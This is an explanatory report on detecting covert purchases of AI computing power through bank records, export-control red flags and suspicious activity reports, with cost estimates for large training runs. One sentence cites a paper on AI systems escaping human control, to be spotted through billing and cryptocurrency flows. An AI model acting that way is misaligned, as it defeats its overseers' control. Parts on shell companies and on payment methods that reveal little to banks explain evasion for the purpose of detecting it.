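# Financial monitoring as a way to detect covert purchases of AI computing power

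## What would financial monitoring of AI development look for?

Financial monitoring of AI development means using records of payments, accounts and company ownership to find out who is buying or renting the computing power behind advanced AI systems. Banks and governments already search such records for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing and bribery, and they call the resulting information financial intelligence. Since 2024 a handful of researchers have suggested using it to detect covert compute procurement, in which someone buys or rents AI computing power while hiding the real user, purpose or destination.

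Financial monitoring could help enforce two kinds of rules. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and its investigators can trace money to catch violators. An international agreement limiting AI training would also need a way to detect violations, but as of October 2026 no such agreement exists, and using banks to help police one has only been proposed.

### What a hidden project has to pay for

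Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which developers usually cluster in large data centres, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The chips must constantly exchange data during training. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a single site gives them fast links and shared memory, and lets one crew maintain everything.

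Few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. The chips are also expensive. An Nvidia H100, which researchers use as a common yardstick, costs roughly $50,000 once it is running in a cluster, based on Rahman's figures. A sizeable hidden project therefore has to spend a lot of money on chips and servers, data centres, or rented capacity.

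AI chips need to be installed in servers with ordinary processors and memory, and network equipment connects the servers. Rahman multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to get the price of the servers, and multiplies that by 1.23 to get the price of the whole cluster, so each dollar spent on chips implies about one more dollar spent on other hardware. Investigators can look for purchases of either the chips or the other hardware. The chips are the better clue because hardly anyone buys them for anything except AI and similar heavy computing.

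A data centre project must pay builders, electricity companies and equipment makers for a building, a power supply and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night. A site of that size needs large water-cooled chiller plants. These payments are weaker evidence than a chip order, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also buy cooling equipment, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines use power just as steadily.

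A company can also rent chips from a cloud provider, which sells the use of its own data centres over the internet. The renter owns no hardware and imports nothing, so it has no shipments for customs officers to inspect. Monitors would have to rely on its recurring payments and whatever the provider knows about it.

Some existing AI chips have no known owner, so a covert buyer could hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling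 on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but do not claim that anyone has built one.

### What would count as a violation

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods may go to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. By mid-2025 the controls on high-end AI chips covered more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The rules sort chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Officials can add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre.

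A seller breaks these rules by supplying a controlled chip to a forbidden destination or user without a licence. The breach is often a diversion, in which the goods go to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or the government. Neither the size of the purchase nor, in general, what the buyer computes determines whether there is a breach, so diverting one server can be an offence even if nobody trains a model on it.

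*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists two violations that inspectors would have to detect under a treaty. One is an unauthorised data centre, such as one with more computing capacity than the agreement allows. The other is an unauthorised training run, such as one that exceeds a fixed number of FLOP or has no licence.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so dividing a run's size by a cluster's speed gives the time the run takes. Rahman gives the combined speed of sixteen H100s as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 63 million seconds, or two years of running continuously. Real clusters run below full speed and would take longer.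 Limiting the size of clusters therefore helps enforce a limit on the size of runs.

There is no agreement on where the limit should lie. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements and verification schemes and found that four give a figure. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global "pause button" for AI development. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both require licenses for large projects and ban the largest.

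| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so the purchases a bank would have to notice differ accordingly. Rahman cites two laws that already use such thresholds, though neither bans training runs above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a California statute imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP.

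Financial records can prove more under export controls than under a treaty. An export-control offence lies in the transaction, so payment records and shipping papers together may come close to establishing it. Under a treaty, they would establish only that somebody had acquired the means to commit an offence, because a thousand chips bought in secret might be used for a permitted purpose such as weather forecasting. Wasil and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that small-scale chip smuggling would deserve a milder response than an illegal training run.

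### From a payment to a report

Any financial monitoring of AI development would build on duties that banks already have. A bank begins with know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, what it does and who its beneficial owner is. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if its papers name someone else. The bank then monitors the customer's transactions. If it suspects that a payment involves a crime, it files a confidential report with the national financial intelligence unit, which passes its analysis of such reports to investigators. In the United States, this unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and the report is called a suspicious activity report (SAR). *BlazingAML* (2026), a paper on software for catching money launderers, describes this sequence as standard practice.

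The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, wants banks to report every suspicious transaction, including attempted ones, whatever the amount. *A Regulatory Compliance Protocol for Asset Interoperability Between Traditional and Decentralized Finance* (2026) reproduces the passage, along with guidance that a transaction should raise suspicion if it does not fit the customer's profile or departs from the customer's usual pattern. Such features are called red flags. They call for closer inquiry but prove nothing alone, and governments have published lists of them for chip purchases.

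*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a study of financial surveillance, observes that there is often no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance, and that an unremarkable payment can become suspicious when combined with other data. This flexibility helps investigators looking for chip buyers, because they can treat a $20 million order from a recently founded furniture importer as more suspicious than the same order from an established cloud company. It also means that a bank needs some idea of what AI procurement normally looks like before it can spot unusual purchases.

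A bank also needs a crime to suspect, such as a breach of export controls. Exceeding a treaty limit, or buying chips in order to exceed it, would qualify only after member states had made it an offence under their own laws.

### The proposal of 2024

In a study published in August 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, monitor transactions to known AI chip makers, and compare financial data with customs information. Financial intelligence is one of ten ways they describe to verify an AI agreement, which range from satellite images to reporting mechanisms inside the chips. They class it among the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that a country can use without the consent of the country it suspects.

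Few companies make the chips, so a government monitoring them would have few accounts to follow. It would learn much less about a buyer who orders finished servers from a reseller, because the chip maker's account would show only the reseller or a server company further up the chain.

The comparison with customs data is the most promising of these tasks, because each set of records can fill a gap in the other. Wasil and colleagues treat customs analysis as a separate method, in which the warning sign is a surge of chip imports into a region far beyond what its declared data centres need. Customs papers identify the importer, and payment records can show who funded it. If an obscure trading company pays $50 million for servers a week after receiving that sum from somebody else, an investigator can pursue the sender as well. Wasil and colleagues do not give an example like this or say how large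 a purchase should be before a bank flags it.

The paper discusses financial intelligence in only a few short paragraphs. As a precedent, it cites a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR) led investigators to an international bribery scheme, several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. It calls the method "potentially adaptable" to undeclared AI development, and that cautious wording is fair because the resemblance is limited. In bribery, the payment is the crime, and the money ends up with someone who has no legitimate reason to receive it. A front company that buys AI servers pays a real seller the going price for real goods. The wrongdoing is in where the servers go next or how someone later uses them, so the payment may look like ordinary trade.

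Wasil and colleagues also note that buyers could evade monitoring by using shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. If a buyer places a shell company between itself and the seller, the bank sees the shell company instead of the buyer. Unless the bank's checks reach the beneficial owner, an alert leads only to a name on a register. Shell companies hinder every other use of financial intelligence too, and banks have decades of practice in dealing with them, but Wasil and colleagues don't estimate how often a bank would identify the real buyer in a chip purchase.

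### Open records in place of bank records

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a system outside the banks that would borrow the anti-money-laundering (AML) practice of combining scattered facts. The system would track legal entities and their chains of ownership, including shell companies used for buying and leasing. It would link them to purchases of chips, memory, racks, cooling and generators; shipments of server equipment; orders split between companies; building permits and new leases; jumps in electricity and water use; job advertisements; and satellite images. An analyst might then notice that a new company with no history has leased a warehouse, applied for a large grid connection and imported servers, though each fact alone would not attract attention.

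All the data would come from open sources, which makes the plan easy to start because volunteers can search company registers themselves. But the data would not include payments, since only a bank or an authority with legal powers can read bank statements. An open register may show who directs a company without showing who funds it, so the plan could find suspicious shell companies but fail to identify the people behind them.

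The post gives little detail on monitoring procurement, the part of its proposal closest to financial monitoring. It suggests using the tender databases of the European Union and the United States government, but these cover purchases by public bodies, so a private company buying chips from a private seller would not appear there. The post calls the idea "very raw" and notes that the suggested sources came from a GPT language model and should serve only as examples. It also mentions a small working precedent, a tool that the author's acquaintances in Ukraine built to query the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity.

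### Later proposals

Researchers have written a good deal about AI verification since 2024, but very little of it develops the financial part. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include financial intelligence. These are the study by Wasil and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), the long report behind MIRI's summary. The report gives the subject two sentences. Scher and Thiergart write that covert projects "might leave a substantial money trail" and that investigators might look at purchases of raw materials, chips and other data-centre components. They cite only Wasil and colleagues for this.

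Scher and Thiergart rate the method highly feasible and think governments could have it in place within a year. By "high" they mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. They generously assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they state low confidence in most of their estimates. Their rating does not cover how many hidden buyers the method would find.

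Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse financial intelligence further, but they list it under the task of keeping new chips under control, which they separate from finding chips that are already hidden. A payment is easiest to catch when the buyer makes it. To find chips sold before the monitoring began, investigators would have to search old records.

Two works from 2026 are more optimistic. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) addresses a different danger, AI systems that escape human control, and proposes watching for billing anomalies, patterns of compute procurement and flows of cryptocurrency. According to the paper, the methods for this exist, but the relevance of such records to AI safety has not been recognised. Rahman goes further and states that very large hardware purchases by private companies in market economies are easy to detect, though he concedes that no single intelligence tool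 would defeat a determined state. He does not test the claim about private buyers. His paper rates the effectiveness of six countermeasures, including chip registries and whistleblower programmes, but not financial intelligence.

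## What can a bank see when someone pays for AI chips?

Rahman's claim that large hardware purchases by private companies are easy to detect depends on someone recognising them, and banks are the obvious candidates. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions*, Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, said in October 2024, "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction." The bank handling the transaction learns who is paying, who is being paid and how much. It usually learns far less about the goods, and how much it learns about them depends on the method of payment.

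### One payment and three banks

Suppose a trading company in Malaysia buys $5 million worth of AI servers from a reseller in California and pays in dollars. The buyer tells its bank to send the money. That bank probably has no account with the seller's bank, so it sends the payment through a correspondent bank, which handles payments for other banks. Here the correspondent is a large New York bank where the Malaysian bank keeps its dollars.

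The Malaysian bank takes $5 million from the buyer's account and sends the New York bank a payment message, usually over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange instructions. The New York bank deducts the sum from the Malaysian bank's dollar account and passes the money and payment details to the reseller's bank, which credits the reseller.

The payment message names the buyer and the seller and gives the amount, currency, date and account details. Addresses and bank codes show which countries are involved. The message can also include a short note about the payment, which may mention "servers" but often contains only an invoice number. Each bank can combine this information with what it already knows about its own customer.

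| Bank | What it knows about the companies | What it knows about the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank in Malaysia | The buyer's owners, business and past payments, but little about the seller | The payment note, and the buyer's answers if the bank asks |
| Correspondent in New York | The names and addresses in the message, and earlier payments that it handled for the same companies | The payment note |
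| Seller's bank in California | The seller's owners, business and past payments, but little about the buyer | The payment note, and the fact that its customer sells servers |

The Malaysian bank can most easily tell that the buyer is a shell company, but it would report its suspicion to Malaysia's financial intelligence unit. The New York bank reports to FinCEN but has never met the buyer. The seller's bank can guess what the money is for, but a server reseller routinely receives multimillion-dollar payments, so this one may not stand out. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert on evasion of the export controls against Russia that pointed banks to SWIFT messages and importers' wire transfers as sources of information. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as an attempt to work around how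 little banks often know about exports.

American banks are involved in this example because the buyer pays in dollars. If the Malaysian company later sells the servers to a firm in China for yuan, the payment may never touch an American bank. The resale can still be illegal because, according to BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), the export rules cover controlled goods even when no American person or bank is involved. But FinCEN would probably receive no report of it, and American records would show an ordinary sale to Malaysia. Axelrod's remark also has exceptions, since a company can ship servers to its own branch abroad without selling them.

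Banks must collect and pass on identifying information for cross-border transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN proposed a much lower threshold but withdrew the six-year-old proposal in November 2026, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported. The withdrawal makes little difference to chip purchases, because a single AI server costs far more than $3,000.

### Open account and letters of credit

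Companies that trust each other usually trade on open account. The seller ships the goods, sends an invoice and waits for payment, often for a month or more. The invoice, packing list and air waybill go directly from seller to buyer, and the banks receive only the payment instruction. By the time the buyer pays, the servers may have been running for weeks. A seller that does not trust a new customer may ask for payment in advance, and the banks then get the same information earlier.

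A letter of credit gives banks much more. It is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller produces certain documents, and it works as follows:

1. The buyer asks its bank to issue the letter, which lists the goods and the documents that the seller must present.
2. The seller's bank receives the letter and informs the seller.
3. The seller ships the servers and gives its bank the documents, typically an invoice and transport papers.
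4. The banks compare the documents with the terms of the letter. If they match, the buyer's bank pays.

The documents normally describe the goods and name the consignee, the company due to receive them. Crowell & Moring note that the file may also include export papers and an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. From these, a bank could see that a furniture importer had ordered 200 AI servers for delivery to a warehouse.

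The bank checks documents, though, and its staff do not inspect the goods. A false end-use certificate that deceives the exporter will probably deceive the bank too. FTI Consulting's *The Emerging Intersection of Export Controls and Financial Crime Compliance* (2026) also describes checking documents for signs of an export offence as arduous work that requires trained staff and investment in technology.

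The larger problem is that the buyer and seller choose how to pay. A covert buyer has good reason to avoid a payment method in which two banks see an end-use certificate. Banks therefore have the best information about the purchases that are least likely to be covert. For other purchases, they rely on names, countries, amounts and what they know about their own customers.

### The red flags of November 2023

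The June 2022 alert contained 22 red flags and a list of goods of special concern, including integrated circuits. It covered only Russia and Belarus, and a May 2023 supplement again dealt with Russia. On 6 November 2023, FinCEN and BIS extended the approach to the rest of the world in notice FIN-2023-NTC2, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023). Its thirteen red flags fall into four groups.

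| What the flag tests | Red flags | What a bank needs in order to check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Little or no web presence; missing or withheld details of end users, end uses or owners; a name or address similar to that of a party on a government list; premises or owners shared with a listed party; a supposedly civilian user at a military address | Its customer file, the lists and a web search |
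| The goods | Goods that do not fit the buyer's business; a price well above the market | A description of the goods, and for the price also the quantity |
| The route | Goods under a letter of credit consigned to the issuing bank, with papers that omit the end user; delivery to a mail centre, trading company or logistics firm; a telephone code that does not match the destination | Shipping papers |
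| The payer | Payment from a company at a transshipment point, or an unusual shipping route; a last-minute switch of payment away from a country of concern; open-account payment linked to a transshipment country or to sensitive technology | Mainly the payment message and earlier payments |

A transshipment point is a place where goods often change hands or carriers on the way to somewhere else. The 2022 alert named eighteen countries as transshipment points for goods going to Russia, including Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, which also have a lot of lawful trade in electronics.

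The New York bank in the example could compare names and addresses with the lists, look for a website, and notice that the money comes from a transshipment country. It could not test most of the flags for goods and routes unless someone sent it the papers. For example, a smuggler might well pay more than the market price for chips, but a bank that knows only the total cannot tell whether $5 million bought twelve servers or twenty.

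Many honest companies would trigger one or more flags. Trading companies routinely receive goods for resale, and new firms may have no website yet. FinCEN and BIS therefore ask banks to consider all the circumstances.

In the notice, FinCEN and BIS ask banks to read any available descriptions of the goods and suggest that they scrutinise "disruptive technology". Their examples include AI chips and graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use for training, as well as quantum and hypersonic technology. The examples appear alongside a description of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department created in February 2023 to investigate illegal acquisitions of such goods.

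It helps that the notice mentions AI chips, but it gives no model names, prices or typical order sizes. A clerk who sees "HGX H100" in a payment note has to know already that it means an Nvidia server platform. All thirteen flags would apply equally to aircraft parts, so they do not describe a normal AI purchase, which a bank would need.

### From an alert to an investigation

An inquiry usually begins with an alert. Software may find a name that resembles one on a government list, or a payment much larger than the customer's earlier ones. Sometimes an employee notices the problem instead. An analyst then reads the customer's file, looks up the other company and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. The analyst can also ask the customer questions. In September 2026 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the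 source of the money, provided they do not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR), according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026).

Under the rules that FinCEN and BIS restate in their notice, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or that someone is using the bank to commit a crime such as export-control evasion. The analyst therefore does not have to prove that the servers went to China.

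When a bank suspects evasion of American export controls outside the Russian cases, FinCEN asks it to write the term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT in a designated field of the form and in the narrative, where the bank explains its suspicion. The bank also marks the activity as "Export Evasion" and, if it can, gives the type of payment and an industry code for the product. It should include everything it has on shipping papers, beneficial owners and the other companies and banks involved. When two banks have each seen part of the same activity, FinCEN encourages them to consider filing together.

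The shared term lets investigators find these reports in FinCEN's database without guessing how each bank described the problem. But it covers every kind of controlled product, so investigators looking for AI chips have to narrow the results by industry code, by the seller's name or by words such as "GPU". That works if the bank knew what its customer was buying. A SAR filed only because a trading company refused to name its owners could concern AI servers, but a search for chips would miss it.

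Banks are not allowed to send a SAR directly to BIS, as Crowell & Moring point out, but BIS can obtain it through FinCEN. When FinCEN announced the reporting term, it said that BIS uses SARs in its investigations and that the Strike Force gives priority to cases involving advanced semiconductors and similar technologies. A bank can also report suspected evasion to BIS through a confidential web form, by email or on a hotline.

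The bank must hand over the documents behind its SAR when FinCEN or an appropriate law enforcement agency asks for them, after verifying that the request is genuine. Investigators can also seek records from the companies in the deal. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes rapid demands for documents once an export investigation is under way, including administrative subpoenas and notices that forbid a company to destroy records.

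| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The bank notices the payment | None fixed |
| The bank files a SAR | 30 days after it first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect |
| Investigators find and read the SAR | None fixed |
| The bank keeps the SAR and its supporting documents | Five years from filing |

The bank's 30-day deadline for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) starts when it detects the suspicious facts, which may be long after the payment. Air freight can carry a server across the Pacific in a day or two. A SAR will therefore rarely stop the first shipment, but it may help investigators intercept a later one or reconstruct the scheme. For urgent cases, FinCEN runs a hotline that passes information to law enforcement.

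The system also depends on FinCEN's computers. In November 2026 the bureau discovered an intrusion and took some systems offline, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. It gave certain filers until 30 December to submit reports due from 18 November onwards, a delay of up to six weeks. FinCEN had not said whether the intruders saw or stole any data. If they did, it could affect investigations, because SARs identify the people and companies that banks suspect.

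### Guidance since 2023

In October 2024 BIS published the guidance for banks that Axelrod was introducing. BIS asks banks to check customers, and sometimes the customers' own customers, against its lists of restricted parties and against lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. If a listed customer trades in goods covered by the export rules, the bank should ask the customer to certify that it has adequate controls.

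BIS recommends that banks generally review transactions for red flags after payment, because it accepts that they lack the information to examine every payment beforehand. If they find a serious problem that they cannot resolve, they should stop dealing with the parties. For cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports, however, BIS recommends a real-time check of the names and addresses of all the parties the bank knows about against a few high-risk lists, such as people who have lost their export privileges and certain military-intelligence organisations. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it has established that the export is lawful. The bank does not have to ask for extra names just to run this check. A newly created shell company will pass because it is not yet on any list.

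BIS followed with guidance specific to AI chips on 13 May 2025, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), written for companies that sell or handle the chips. Its eleven red flags include a customer that received no such chips before the October 2022 controls, a customer that gives a home address and has no other place to put the hardware, and an unknown delivery site. A seller should also find out when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. A bank has much of that information on its own customers but no obvious way to learn about their earlier chip imports.

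None of the eleven flags concerns the payment itself. Morrison Foerster partly fills this gap with two warning signs for banks, drawn from recent prosecutions. One is a payment from a company that is neither the listed end user nor the consignee and has no apparent connection with the deal. The other is a newly formed company that begins making large cross-border payments soon after new export controls take effect. The first is probably the stronger clue, but a bank can spot it only if it has the shipping papers. It can spot the second from its account records and the date the controls took effect.

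FinCEN does not appear to have issued a follow-up alert on AI chips in 2026. Its running list of publications, *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, shows none up to mid-June and still includes the 2023 notice. Morrison Foerster's review of July to September describes alerts on student-aid fraud and investment scams. In October, FinCEN warned banks about Iranian abuse of religious charities, according to National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Charity Networks*. Banks adjust their monitoring to such alerts, so a bank with limited staff has had more encouragement to look for fraud and Iranian money than for GPU purchases.

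BIS acted on AI chips several times in 2026, mainly with exporters and data centres in mind. In January, according to Morrison Foerster, it agreed to consider licences for selling some older AI chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. At the end of May it stated that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports that Chinese firms had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A payment from a Malaysian subsidiary looks Malaysian, so a bank can recognise the problem only by tracing the subsidiary's ownership to its parent.

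In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies founded in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners, according to Morrison Foerster's quarterly review. Banks still have to check their customers, but investigators who find an American front company cannot count on FinCEN's register to show who owns it.

A rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 may help banks more. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as destinations that will require a licence, with an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States. Before the rule, a bank that saw a Malaysian company pay for AI servers had no particular reason to expect a licence, but now the country and a description of the goods are enough to justify asking for one.

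### When a bank breaks the law itself

A bank can commit an export offence by financing someone else's offence. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to finance or service controlled goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. According to BIS, this rule applies to banks anywhere in the world.

A bank's liability depends on whether it had "knowledge" of the violation, meaning that it was certain of the violation or aware that one was highly probable. Investigators may infer that awareness from evidence that the bank consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. An ordinary payment with an uninformative note would not normally create liability, but a bank takes on risk if it learns something suspicious and goes ahead anyway.

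BIS singles out four red flags that may each be enough to establish knowledge:

- a customer's refusal to give details such as the end user, the end use or the company's owners;
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list;
- an address shared with certain listed parties, or one that BIS has identified as a high diversion risk;
- a last-minute change that moves a payment away from a country of concern.

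This is stricter than the 2023 notice, which emphasised considering all the circumstances. Suppose the New York bank discovers after the $5 million payment that the buyer shares an office with a company on the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Processing that payment in good faith does not by itself put the bank in breach, but the bank risks liability if it handles another payment for the same buyer without first finding a satisfactory explanation.

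The bank can settle the matter by confirming that the goods need no licence or that the exporter has one. BIS will not tell a bank whether a licence exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. It can use the application number to check a licence application's status in a BIS tracking system.

Under the penalties FinCEN and BIS set out in 2023, a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving that the violation was wilful. For the $5 million server order, the civil penalty could reach $10 million.

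So far the threat to banks has been largely theoretical. Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime* reported after the 2024 guidance that the government had never publicly disclosed an action against a bank under General Prohibition 10. In February 2026 FTI Consulting still described banks as historically untouched by export-control enforcement. Lawyers expect more pressure on banks. Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* (2025) quotes one speaker, Soliman, as saying BIS had begun to see the financial sector as its "eyes and ears".

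A bank still faces the risk after filing a SAR. Crowell & Moring warn that a report may prompt BIS to question the bank, and BIS says it sometimes responds to a SAR by giving the bank further information that establishes knowledge of a violation. The bank must then avoid financing any more illegal exports, if necessary by ending its relationship with the customer. Closing the account protects the bank, but the bank can then no longer see where the customer's money comes from.

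## How large are the payments, and would they stand out?

A bank sees the amount of every payment it handles, even when it knows nothing about the goods. If secret AI training required payments far larger than those in ordinary trade, their size alone could raise suspicion. The largest training runs cost more than most companies ever spend, but the lawful market for AI chips has grown so large that even these sums can go unnoticed.

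### From FLOP to dollars

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the duties in California's statute begin, makes a convenient example. The calculation uses Nvidia's H100:

1. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the run achieves 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
2. A single chip would need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours.
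3. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so about 32,000 chips working together can finish in that time.
4. At $22,900 each, the chips cost about $735 million.
5. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour (one chip working for one hour), renting them costs about $140 million to $210 million.

The price of $22,900 is an average across two chip models in the case of Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling. The company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 of the newer H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*. The Wire China describes one order in the case, for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s at $55.6 million. If each model's price was the same in every order, the totals imply about $22,300 for an H100 and $23,600 for an H200. Using the H100 price would reduce the bill by only about $20 million.

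A buyer who can wait needs fewer chips. Over a year, the same run takes about 7,900 H100s, which cost about $180 million. Waiting makes each monthly rental payment smaller, but the total rent stays the same because the run uses the same number of chip-hours.

### Servers, buildings and electricity

The chips in the Hao Global order came mounted on baseboards, eight to a board, without the rest of the server. Rahman's multipliers give the cost of complete servers and of the network that joins them. The table assumes $10 million per megawatt of capacity for the building and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The site needs about 32 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s.

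| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s | $735 million | $735 million |
| Rest of the servers | $470 million | $1.21 billion |
| Network | $280 million | $1.48 billion |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $320 million | $1.80 billion |
| Electricity for 90 days | $6 million | $1.81 billion |

A hidden project that owns everything would spend about $1.8 billion, though it could save most of the $320 million by moving into an existing data centre. Renting costs roughly a tenth as much because the renter pays for only 90 days' use of equipment that lasts for years.

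The payments would also go to many different companies. The electricity supplier would receive about $2 million a month, and a bank that handled only the construction payments would see a $320 million building project with no obvious connection to AI.

### Newer chips and 2026 prices

Few developers would now choose the H100 for a large new project. Nvidia's next-generation B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for numbers of the same length. At 40% of that peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 31 million chip-hours, or 14,300 chips for 90 days. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $570 million, and each $10,000 difference in the price of a B200 would change that total by $143 million. With Rahman's multipliers, the whole cluster would cost about $1.15 billion. Training with shorter, less precise numbers can make either chip up to twice as fast, which could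 halve the cost again.

Rental prices rose during 2026. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites the data firm Silicon Data, which put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August. Over the same months, the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual H100 transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius charges more for on-demand capacity, at $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

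| Price in 2026 | H100 per hour | Rent for 10^26 FLOP | B200 per hour | Rent for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, August | nearly $3 | about $205 million | $5.50 to $5.80 | $170 million to $180 million |
| Transaction index, October | $2.74 | $190 million | no figure | no figure |
| Median advertised rate, October | $3.53 | $245 million | no figure | no figure |
| Nebius on demand, October | $4.50 | $310 million | $8.50 | $260 million |

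The same computation can therefore cost from $170 million to $310 million within a few months. Even the trend is uncertain. Silicon Data's figures imply that B200 rents rose by less than a quarter between January and August, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using another company's data, reported a 120% rise since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In late November, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, by as much as 35%, according to *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal newsletter (josiahwaters, 2026).

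A bank needs a reference price to tell whether an invoice is unusually high. It may soon have a better one for rentals, because S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States. These assessments would help only if the invoice states the chip model and the number of hours rented.

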